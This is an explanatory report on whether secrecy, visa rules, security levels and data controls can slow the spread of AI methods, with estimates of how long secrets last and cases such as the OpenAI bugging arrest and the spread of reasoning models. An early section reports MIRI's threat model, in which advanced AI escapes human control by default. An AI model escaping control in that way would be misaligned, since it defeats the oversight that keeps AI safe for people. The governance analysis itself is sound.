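# Can policy keep AI talent, know-how and data from spreading?

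## What keeps people from building advanced AI besides a lack of chips?

To make a modern AI model, a company runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a program on thousands of specialized chips. The program gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers, called model weights, to improve its outputs. The weights fit in a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Governments that want to limit who can build these models have relied mainly on compute governance, meaning rules on AI chips, the equipment that makes them and the data centers that hold them.

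Chips alone are not enough to build advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international panel of experts, lists three inputs to progress at the frontier: compute (computing power), algorithmic advances and data. Talent is a fourth, because people have to find the methods, choose the data and get the training run to work. Governments and companies can restrict these other inputs too, by keeping methods secret, limiting publication, refusing visas, binding employees by contract and restricting access to data.

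One such secret became public in 2022, when researchers at DeepMind published evidence that developers were making their language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculated that correcting the balance cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. This finding, which can be summarized in one sentence, is an example of an algorithmic insight, a technique, method or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build.

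### Why the number of developers matters

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organization, warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a theft or leak of algorithmic insights could save an adversary years of work. People who fear a catastrophe from AI itself have another reason to care about the spread of these insights. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development. They expect AI systems far more capable than people to escape human control by default, because nobody yet knows how to give such systems reliable goals. Each additional group that can build one then adds another chance of a fatal mistake and another party that must agree for a halt to hold. They add that spreading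 a model that is harmless in itself can still be dangerous if it helps people do AI research.

Suppose, for illustration, that each capable developer had an independent 2% chance of making a fatal error each year. The chance that at least one of them would make such an error in a given year would be about 6% with three developers and about 45% with thirty. Real developers copy one another's methods and precautions, so their risks are not independent, and the real risk from thirty of them is probably lower than this calculation implies. But latecomers in a hurry may take less care than the pioneers did.

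### Methods, know-how and data

Discussions of "AI knowledge" often lump together things that spread in quite different ways.

Written methods, such as papers, code, design documents and the settings of a training run, cost almost nothing to copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company can lock model weights on a few secure servers, but its insights are on developers' hard drives, in chat channels and in people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. No one can take those insights back once they leak. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) rates continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse.

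Tacit know-how is practical skill that people learn by doing and written instructions do not fully convey, such as knowing which of twenty promising tricks will work at large scale or why a training run has gone wrong. It spreads as people change jobs and talk to each other. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research group Epoch AI, describes researchers changing employers, gossiping and reconstructing rivals' work from public hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several other companies released their own within months.

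Those cases suggest that competent people who know something is possible can often work out how to do it. But the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that developers who copy others still have to find out what works. An experienced hire from a leading company could probably save them some of that work. Barnett adds that fairly few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might at least know whom to watch. That advantage shrinks as AI systems take over research work, because anyone with a copy of the model then has skills that once required particular people.

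Data may be public, private or generated by models. Public text from the web is open to nearly everyone. Private data includes expert-written examples and simulated tasks for models to practice on, and supplying it has become a large business. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Model-generated data matters because of distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities using about 3% of the parent's training compute. A rival does not need much data to do this. Epoch AI estimates that distilling the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 requires around 4 billion tokens (word fragments), and says MiniMax may have drawn 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

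Each of these calls for its own kind of measure.

| What spreads | How others get it | What can slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Written methods | Publication, leaks, theft | Company secrecy, limits on publication |
| Tacit know-how | Hiring, visits, conversation | Visa, nationality and travel rules; employment contracts; trade-secret law |
| Public data | Downloading | Limits on collection and reuse |
| Private data | Purchase, leaks, theft | Secrecy, contracts, controls on transfer |
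| Model-generated data | Questions put to a rival's model | Limits on who may use the model and how much |

Refusing visas does not contain methods already published in journals, and engineers can still leave for better-paid jobs under a publication ban. Trade-secret law covers both documents and departing employees, but it offers little protection against a rival who works out the same idea independently.

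### Delay, and how to judge it

These measures don't have to be perfect to be useful. Here, a barrier is anything that delays an actor in building a given AI capability or raises its cost. Maintaining a barrier means continuing to spend resources to delay the actor.

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, another RAND study, reasons that each actor compares what an AI capability is worth to it with what it costs to acquire. After someone has demonstrated the capability, that cost tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. A growing number of actors then find the capability worth acquiring, so enforcers have more actors to watch even if the rules never change. Measures that raise the cost delay this for a limited time, which Sytsma recommends using to build defenses around the particular materials or steps that turn an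 AI capability into a harm.

If we treat a barrier as a delay, we can judge a measure by its feasibility, durability and downsides. A measure is feasible if a government or company can put it into effect, which includes having the legal power and being able to notice violations. Its durability is how long it delays rivals, including the time they need to find a way around it. Its downsides include expense, slower research, lost recruits, restrictions on people's freedom and damage to open science. A measure can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a company can easily tell its staff not to publish an idea, but a competitor may publish the same idea within a year.

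### What a secret is worth in time

Researchers compare secret methods with chips by using effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a company trains a model with 10^25 calculations, and its methods are three times as efficient as last year's, it gets the result that would have taken 3 × 10^25 calculations a year earlier. A rival that lacks the better methods needs three times the computing power to match it. A rich rival may buy the extra chips, but one that cannot get them cannot make up the difference this way, so secrecy and chip controls reinforce each other.

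The most widely used estimate of how fast methods improve comes from Ho and colleagues. They gathered results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predict standard collections of text. Their starting point was a known relationship between a model's prediction error L, its number of learned values N and the amount of training text D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The researchers then let N and D count for more each year, as if the same model and text had grown, and estimated the growth rate that best explained the falling errors. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is roughly a threefold gain a year, with an interval from a little under twofold to a little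 over sixfold.

We can therefore measure a secret's value in years of general progress. If methods in general improve by a factor g each year, a secret that improves efficiency by a factor k is worth ln k / ln g years. At g = 3, a secret that triples efficiency is worth one year, and one that improves it sixfold is worth about 1.6 years. Ho and colleagues made a similar conversion for the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. They estimated that it improved efficiency about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of the field's progress.

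The threefold figure is a historical estimate that leaves out everything developers do to a model after its main training run, which now includes the training that produces reasoning models. It also cannot separate better algorithms from better data. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, has since argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that much of the measured gain may come from data, which would make controlling data more important than the phrase "algorithmic progress" suggests. His best guess for training is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He concedes that one of his papers assumed all companies have equally good methods at any given moment, which makes it less useful for estimating the value of secrets.

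Some estimates are higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher tracked how the least compute used to reach each level of capability fell over time. His weighted average was about sixtyfold a year, though Epoch AI gives his overall guess as twentyfold. This kind of method relies on few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a similar direct comparison, got estimates from twofold to 400-fold a year with a median around tenfold, and called the approach quite unreliable.

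The newest estimate is lower again. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), an October paper from the research organization GovAI, pools four estimates into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. This mostly measures how quickly the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score has fallen, rather than the compute needed to train one. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of efficiency progress disagree by an order of magnitude. Estimates of a secret's value are therefore just as uncertain.

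| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Worth of a threefold secret | Worth of a sixfold secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Tadepalli | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 6 months | 9 months |
| 60× | MIRI | 3 months | 5 months |

The faster the field moves, the shorter the lead any one secret gives. These figures also assume that the rival doesn't learn the secret but gets all the other progress, and they don't show how long that will last. Progress is also uneven from year to year, so a few secrets may be worth a great deal and most of them very little. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The gains from that move depend heavily on the size of the training run.

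### Where people disagree

Some people argue that hardware is the only input worth trying to control, since chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories. The evidence on copying partly supports this view. Epoch AI concludes that borrowed ideas and distillation narrow a tenfold gap in compute but probably do not close it. If so, a government that controls chips can tolerate a good deal of leakage in everything else.

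Barnett replies that chip controls weaken over time unless something also slows the research. If a treaty banned training runs above a fixed amount of compute, and research made training three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run just under the limit could accomplish what once took 27 times as much compute. With tenfold yearly gains, it could accomplish what once took a thousand times as much. The limit would have to keep falling, and would eventually cover clusters too small for anyone to find. Barnett therefore thinks governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would need some limits on research as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which secrets deserve protection, but they think companies can make theft substantially harder with ordinary, practical steps.

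Others consider the spread of AI unavoidable or desirable. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. People who think spread is unavoidable may still accept sacrifices for a few months' delay, as Sytsma would, but those who think it desirable count the delay as a loss. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in a 2024 essay that openness protects users' privacy, lets many outsiders check models for faults and brings in improvements from the wider community. By April 2026, Meta seemed to be backing away from openness, according to Epoch AI, though it apparently still planned to offer open versions of its next models eventually.

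## How can AI developers keep their methods secret, and what does it cost them?

An AI company can easily stop publishing its methods, but it is harder to keep spies, thieves and talkative employees from spreading them. The most detailed public guide to the problem, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, RAND, July 2026), sets out what a company would have to do to protect a method against increasingly strong attackers.

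The team started from RAND's 2024 framework for protecting model weights and asked 20 experts how it would need to change. Ten of them met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and ten took part remotely. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for weak and strong attackers and which defenses would work. The team compared the two sets of ratings to find where a proposed level of protection was too weak or needlessly strong. It also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each to test its findings.

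The results are expert judgments rather than measurements, so the choice of experts matters. Most worked in security as engineers, managers, or specialists in hardware or human spying. RAND lists only one participant for AI research and one for AI safety. They probably knew much more about how secrets get out than about how much guarding them slows a company's research.

The team identified 44 attack routes in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar hacking: running unauthorized code, abusing login credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks through AI tools, human intelligence (getting secrets out of people), surveillance and other unusual access to data or networks, physical access to equipment, and attacks through suppliers. Thirty-eight of the routes also threaten model weights. The other six are new, mainly because people can pass on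 an idea by talking about it or letting someone see it.

### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

RAND advised in 2024 that model weights be kept on servers and off laptops, even at the second of its five levels of protection. This rules out many attacks at once. Methods can't be confined this way because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, each of which needs a different kind of protection.

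How easily a secret leaks also depends on its size. A training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is a lot to copy. But the central idea of the transformer can be explained in a short conversation, and workshop participants said that something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't protect itself by guarding only a few large, obvious assets.

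Outsiders can also infer some methods from the product, as they did with reasoning models, so a training trick is easier to keep secret if the product doesn't reveal it.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterward, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Secrecy about training methods therefore matters most against rivals who already have those resources, and they can also afford the best spies. Methods for improving a finished model are an exception, because a small team can apply them cheaply to a model that anyone can download.

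The experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning secrets obtained through people, including employees who unintentionally give something away at a conference or over drinks. They rated several kinds of attack as feasible even for amateurs, because success depends more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They also pointed to a newer danger inside the company, which is that an AI coding assistant that can read all of its code may show one team's secrets to another.

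### Five levels of protection

RAND matches each level of protection to a type of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and is meant for a company that has also taken RAND's recommended measures for protecting weights at that level.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
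| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

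The figures for level 3 describe outside groups. An insider has far less money and usually less skill than these groups, but already has access to the secrets. RAND groups insiders with syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment.

Level 1 requires little beyond ordinary good practice, such as software that detects intrusions on important computers. At level 2 the company encrypts the disks that hold sensitive methods, bans sending those methods over insecure channels, trains its staff, protects whistleblowers and follows a set procedure when someone leaves. Teams begin to share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. All this costs little, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most companies with AI secrets have already done it or should want to.

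Daily work begins to suffer at level 3. The company labels documents by sensitivity, tracks who has them and restricts copying and screenshots. Researchers cannot use their own devices or plug in removable drives. The company screens new hires, does spot checks and runs software to detect unusual employee behavior. Defense contractors already work much like this, so it is feasible for a business. But researchers now need permission to see colleagues' code that they could once browse out of curiosity.

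At level 4, the measures also affect employees' private lives. Staff must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. They can work remotely only from approved places, and security staff screen them as they leave secure workspaces. It takes two people to open the most sensitive material. Some computers have no connection to outside networks, and secure buildings have no wireless internet. The company soundproofs and shields rooms against eavesdropping, and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. A company that makes its own assistant can run it inside the secure network, but must then stop it from carrying information between teams.

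Level 5 resembles a secret weapons program. Only people with a government security clearance, or an equivalent check, can see the most protected methods. They work in isolated, physically hardened facilities, never remotely, and the company restricts their travel. RAND's list of measures includes onsite living quarters. The rules allow no exceptions, even to fix a failed system. Despite these measures, RAND makes a weaker claim for level 5 than for level 4. It says a level 4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations it is built to stop, but only that a level 5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to do the same.

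### Dividing up the secret

The experts put most of their hope in compartmentalization, which means dividing secret information so that each person sees only what their job requires. At level 2 this is an informal habit. At level 3 each compartment has a code name, a list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreement. At level 4 the company's computers enforce the boundaries, so that even an administrator in one compartment cannot open another's files. At level 5 nobody is allowed to belong to more than one of the top compartments, and each compartment may buy its equipment through separate suppliers.

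A secret is less likely to leak if fewer people know it. If 1,000 people know it and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. With 50 people, it is about 5%. Compartments also limit the damage from a spy hired by mistake, since the spy can take only one part of the whole.

But AI research often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it especially hard to keep people within one compartment. Compartments also waste scarce chips, because a team that cannot see another team's failed experiments will repeat some of them. Senior managers are hard to confine too, because someone has to know enough about every project to decide which ones get computing power.

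The experts agreed that compartments are important and that insiders are a primary risk. They broadly agreed on what levels 1 and 2 should contain, but disagreed about expensive physical protection such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered it essential for defending against a state.

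The experts disagreed most sharply about productivity. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was necessary to stop a capable state and that it would be very disruptive, but they differed on whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption. RAND doesn't estimate how much each security level would slow research, so the experts had no way to settle the question.

### The recorder at OpenAI

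In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI discovered a threat of the kind that concerned RAND's experts. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder on September 30 in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. On October 9 the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors say he was not authorized to use the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research and business plans.

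The OpenAI conference room had no camera when someone placed the recorder there. OpenAI then installed one, and the FBI says it filmed Alfozan, an employee, entering and checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, but that statement does not cover what people said in the room.

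Prosecutors charged Alfozan with a single offense, using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications. As of mid-November, they had not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. They did not say in their complaint what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. He has pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison (Constantin 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). The trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

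Prosecutors have made wider allegations in arguing that the OpenAI engineer should stay in jail. In October they said a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting him for a job on a new AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). A month later they added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). His lawyer replied that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was continuing, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

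In October Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held, but on November 24 he allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. In early December prosecutors asked a judge to send Alfozan back to jail because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

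Whoever planted the recorder, and why, anyone who could walk around the office could have exploited the same weakness. RAND's level 3 includes locking down ports and regularly inspecting sensitive equipment, and level 4 bans outside devices from secure research areas. But an executive meeting room may not count as a research area, and compartmentalizing information does little to protect conversations among the few people who are supposed to know about everything. OpenAI found the recorder within days, so its defenses were not negligible.

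### What companies were doing by late 2026

AI companies had begun hiring for counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping spies, well before the arrest. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures for this hiring that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
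| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. If all 71 of the 2026 hires were paid that much, they would cost the three companies a total of $14 million to $36 million a year, which is trivial for businesses of this size. Finding experienced people is harder. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that there are not enough of them to meet demand.

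OpenAI also closes off parts of its premises with tents and turnstiles, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. These details come from a Financial Times investigation summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly and monitors insider risks. It also told investors, in documents for its stock market listing, that people had applied for jobs there under false identities.

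Several of these measures belong to RAND's level 3, and closed-off workspaces point toward level 4. Outsiders cannot tell from these measures which level a company has reached, because secrets can still leak through one neglected route. The hiring figures show how seriously companies take the threat, but not how many secrets still leak.

### The case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for much stricter secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He said leading American AI companies were protecting some of the country's most important secrets no better than an ordinary startup would. By his account, thousands of people had access, with almost no background checks or limits on what each person could see, and outsiders could learn a good deal by going to parties in San Francisco or looking through office windows.

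He assumed that methods would become about three times as efficient each year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, until AI matched human abilities generally. By then, the accumulated secrets could be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. He pointed out that the United States was accepting large costs to American investors for chip controls that might triple the cost of computing for Chinese companies, while letting methods of similar value leak.

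He also thought methods needed protection years before weights did. The weights of a 2024 model would soon be obsolete, but researchers were then developing the techniques that would come after simple training on internet text, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He predicted that without better security the key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months. A lead of a year or two would give American developers time to make very powerful systems safe, but they would be forced to race if their lead were only a month or two.

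He answered the objection that short ideas cannot stay secret by citing trading firms. People at such firms had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their advantage, yet the firms keep it. He guessed that only dozens of people at a company need to know exactly how a given breakthrough works, even if many more know the general idea. The company could vet and closely watch those people. The comparison is encouraging, but AI researchers, unlike trading firms, had a tradition of publishing their best ideas until a few years ago.

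Aschenbrenner argued that the productivity lost to security is a collective problem. A company that slowed its research by 10% to improve security would fall about five weeks behind an equally good competitor each year, so no company wants to go first. If every American company slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others. The country would still move at 90% of its speed and keep the resulting advantage over foreign rivals, which he considered far better than having everything stolen at once.

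That comparison leaves out the progress a rival can make without stealing. Suppose that Chinese developers, through their own research and published work, advance 70% as fast as American companies would at full speed. American companies working at 90% would then gain about ten weeks on them each year. If Chinese developers could manage 90% by themselves, even perfect secrecy would gain the Americans nothing, and above 90% the Americans would lose ground. The 10% slowdown is only an example. If level 5 halved the speed of research, secrecy would help only against a rival that could manage less than 50% by itself.

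The same problem affects his estimate of what secrets are worth. If better methods bring a threefold gain each year, ten times the computing power equals about two years of progress, and 100 times equals about four. Secrecy is worth that much only if it keeps a rival that far behind, and the rival can't close the gap through independent discoveries or distillation.

### What has changed since 2024

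Events have weakened this part of Aschenbrenner's case. Within a year of his warning, the Chinese company DeepSeek had one of the techniques he most wanted to protect, and published it. Its January 2025 paper described how it had used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model R1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek's models as performing about as well as leading American ones on several tests, with roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget, though analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

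His forecast could still be right about theft, since successful spying rarely becomes public, but Chinese companies could have got this far without it. He also expected American labs to be years ahead if they could defend their secrets. The open-weight models that trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026 are evidence against that. But those releases don't show how far ahead the best companies are with models and methods they haven't shared.

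Companies have moved toward the security he wanted. His description of labs with hardly any vetting or internal barriers no longer fits companies that hire intelligence officers and screen off parts of their offices. The government's attitude has changed too. Announcing the OpenAI arrest, FBI director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

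### Which steps need the government

Companies can carry out levels 1 to 3, and much of level 4, by themselves. They can divide up information, soundproof a room and keep phones out of it without anyone's permission. They can also make strict rules a condition of employment, though researchers who dislike them may leave for a competitor with looser ones. A common minimum standard would reduce that problem within a country, but a government would probably have to impose it.

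Other steps depend on powers or experience that companies lack. Aschenbrenner's examples are the authority to vet employees intensively and threaten leakers with prison, and the expertise of the National Security Agency. He wanted the agency to test the companies' defenses by attacking them regularly. A security expert told him that even after a private crash program to improve security, China could probably still steal a company's weights if it made that its top priority. RAND's researchers agree that levels 4 and 5 might require help from the national security community. Level 5 buildings need specialized construction and a strict approval process, which can take years, as can finding staff and getting them security clearances.

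Because preparation takes a long time, it makes sense to start early. Aschenbrenner argued that tightening security gradually would disrupt research less than a sudden crackdown, and RAND advises companies that might someday need the top security levels to begin planning now. Government involvement doesn't guarantee security, though. Aschenbrenner concedes that the US government's record is imperfect, and his examples of successful espionage include the theft of 22 million of its security clearance files.

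## How long does a secret method give an advantage?

A company that stopped every spy and every careless leak could still lose its secrets, because other people are working on the same problems. Rivals may make the same discovery, infer the method from a product, or try harder once they know that something works. A rival that has the method may also publish it.

A company has little control over how long a secret method gives it an advantage, because a competitor may publish the same discovery. In 2022, DeepMind published its finding that language models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay drafted by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this. Neither company could have prevented the publication by improving its own security.

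Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can also work out parts of a released model's design from its test scores, its answers and how quickly it responds. Anyone who has the weights can learn more.

Sometimes just knowing that something can be done helps other labs do it. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's success leads others to put real effort into what had looked like a gamble. The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 knew the program's broad design, but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Their version scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and probably used about half the computing power. DeepMind published its full method in July 2021, on the same day the academics' program came out, so we don't know how long they would have needed to close the gap.

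A secret can also become worthless without getting out, if someone finds a better method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time an insight stays valuable its "shelf life", whether it ends because the secret gets out or because a better method replaces it. They think it ranges from weeks to years.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that n people inside a company know a method, that each of them leaks it at a rate of h a year, and that outsiders rediscover it at a rate of d a year. If d is 1, outsiders would need a year on average. If the rates are constant and the events are independent, we can add the rates together, and the secret lasts on average

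T = 1/(nh + d) years.

With 100 insiders, a leak rate of 0.5% each and d = 1, the total rate is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 a year, so the secret lasts 8 months. It lasts about 11 months if the company tells only 20 people, and 12 months if the company stops every leak. No security measure can make the secret last longer than 1/d, the time outsiders need to find it for themselves.

The result is very different when outsiders are unlikely to find the method.

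| Average time outsiders need | 100 insiders | 20 insiders | No leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (d = 4) | 2.7 months | 2.9 months | 3 months |
| 1 year (d = 1) | 8 months | 11 months | 12 months |
| 10 years (d = 0.1) | 20 months | 5 years | 10 years |

Cutting the number of insiders to 20 extends the advantage by more than three years if outsiders need ten years to find the method themselves, but by only about a week if they need three months. A company would therefore do best to save its strictest and most disruptive measures for ideas that nobody else is close to finding, although it usually doesn't know which ideas those are.

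How long a particular secret lasts also depends heavily on luck. A secret that lasts 8 months on average has only a 22% chance of surviving a full year, and a 50% chance of ending within five and a half months.

The model assumes the advantage ends when the first outsider finds the secret, but that outsider may also keep quiet, and then both companies still have an advantage over everyone else. The model also assumes that d stays the same, but d rises with the number of capable groups in the field. If ten groups would each need ten years on average, one of them will probably succeed within a year or so. A company can also make d jump by releasing a product that shows the method works.

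### How the method behind reasoning models spread

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, while the company's previous model solved 12%. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem in a long "chain of thought" before answering, and that the results improved with more of this training and with more time to work on each problem. But it did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the way it scored the model's attempts.

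OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train models on that reasoning.

Outsiders started trying to reproduce o1 at once. In October, Qin and colleagues (2024), in the first part of *O1 Replication Journey*, described their attempts to rebuild it from the little that was public, including the failures. By late November, Huang and colleagues (2024), in the project's second part, had taken a shortcut. They used distillation, training a model on o1's own outputs, to beat the preview version on difficult mathematics, which gave them the ability without the method. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) proposed a roadmap for reproducing the method itself.

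DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with its weights and a recipe. The core of the recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) fits in a paragraph. The researchers gave an existing language model a problem in mathematics, programming or logic and had it write 16 answers. A program checked whether each final answer was correct and in the right format, and gave it a score r. The researchers then compared each score with the rest of the group:

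A = (r − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

DeepSeek adjusted the model to make answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right answer then gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This training requires only problems with answers that a program can check, not worked solutions from people. During it, the AIME score of an early version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then added several stages to make the reasoning readable and to improve the model at other tasks.

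Buck and Anders date the project behind o1 to November 2023 at the latest, so OpenAI had the method for about ten months before it previewed the results. It then had about four more months before DeepSeek published a similar recipe that anyone could download.

This fits the idea that d jumps when a product appears. An average wait of four months corresponds to d = 3. With 100 insiders and the leak rate used above, stopping every leak at that point would have gained OpenAI about two and a half weeks. We cannot determine the true rate from one case, and other companies may have been quicker than DeepSeek. Epoch AI reports a rumor that Anthropic had reasoning models working within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

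Buck and Anders have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about this kind of training. If so, OpenAI badly underestimated how much its secret was worth during those first ten months.

### Secrets that lasted

Secrets may last longest when no product reveals them. Buck and Anders think OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning for AI agents would not by itself bring massive gains. Companies can keep such failures secret for a long time because they don't release products based on them, so rivals may use scarce computing power repeating the same experiments.

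Buck and Anders's other example is character training, which gives a model a consistent personality and values. They say outsiders know very little about how the leading companies do it. One reader disagreed, pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both written about their work on it. The reader may be thinking of the aims and general approach, while Buck and Anders are asking for implementation details.

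Any such list leaves out the most successful secrets, because nobody outside the company knows about them. This omission makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

A more recent case is computer hacking. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, could also do this. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people see its competitors, but a US government center had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities twelve days earlier.

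Most rivals had never been able to query Mythos Preview, yet Anthropic's lead lasted only about a month longer than OpenAI's lead after the o1 preview. Zhipu may have reached a similar result with different methods. If so, Anthropic's methods stayed secret but gave it less of an advantage.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

People often use the lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones to judge how long secrets last. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated this lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that had matched an open model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek's R1 had been 130 days behind at its release.

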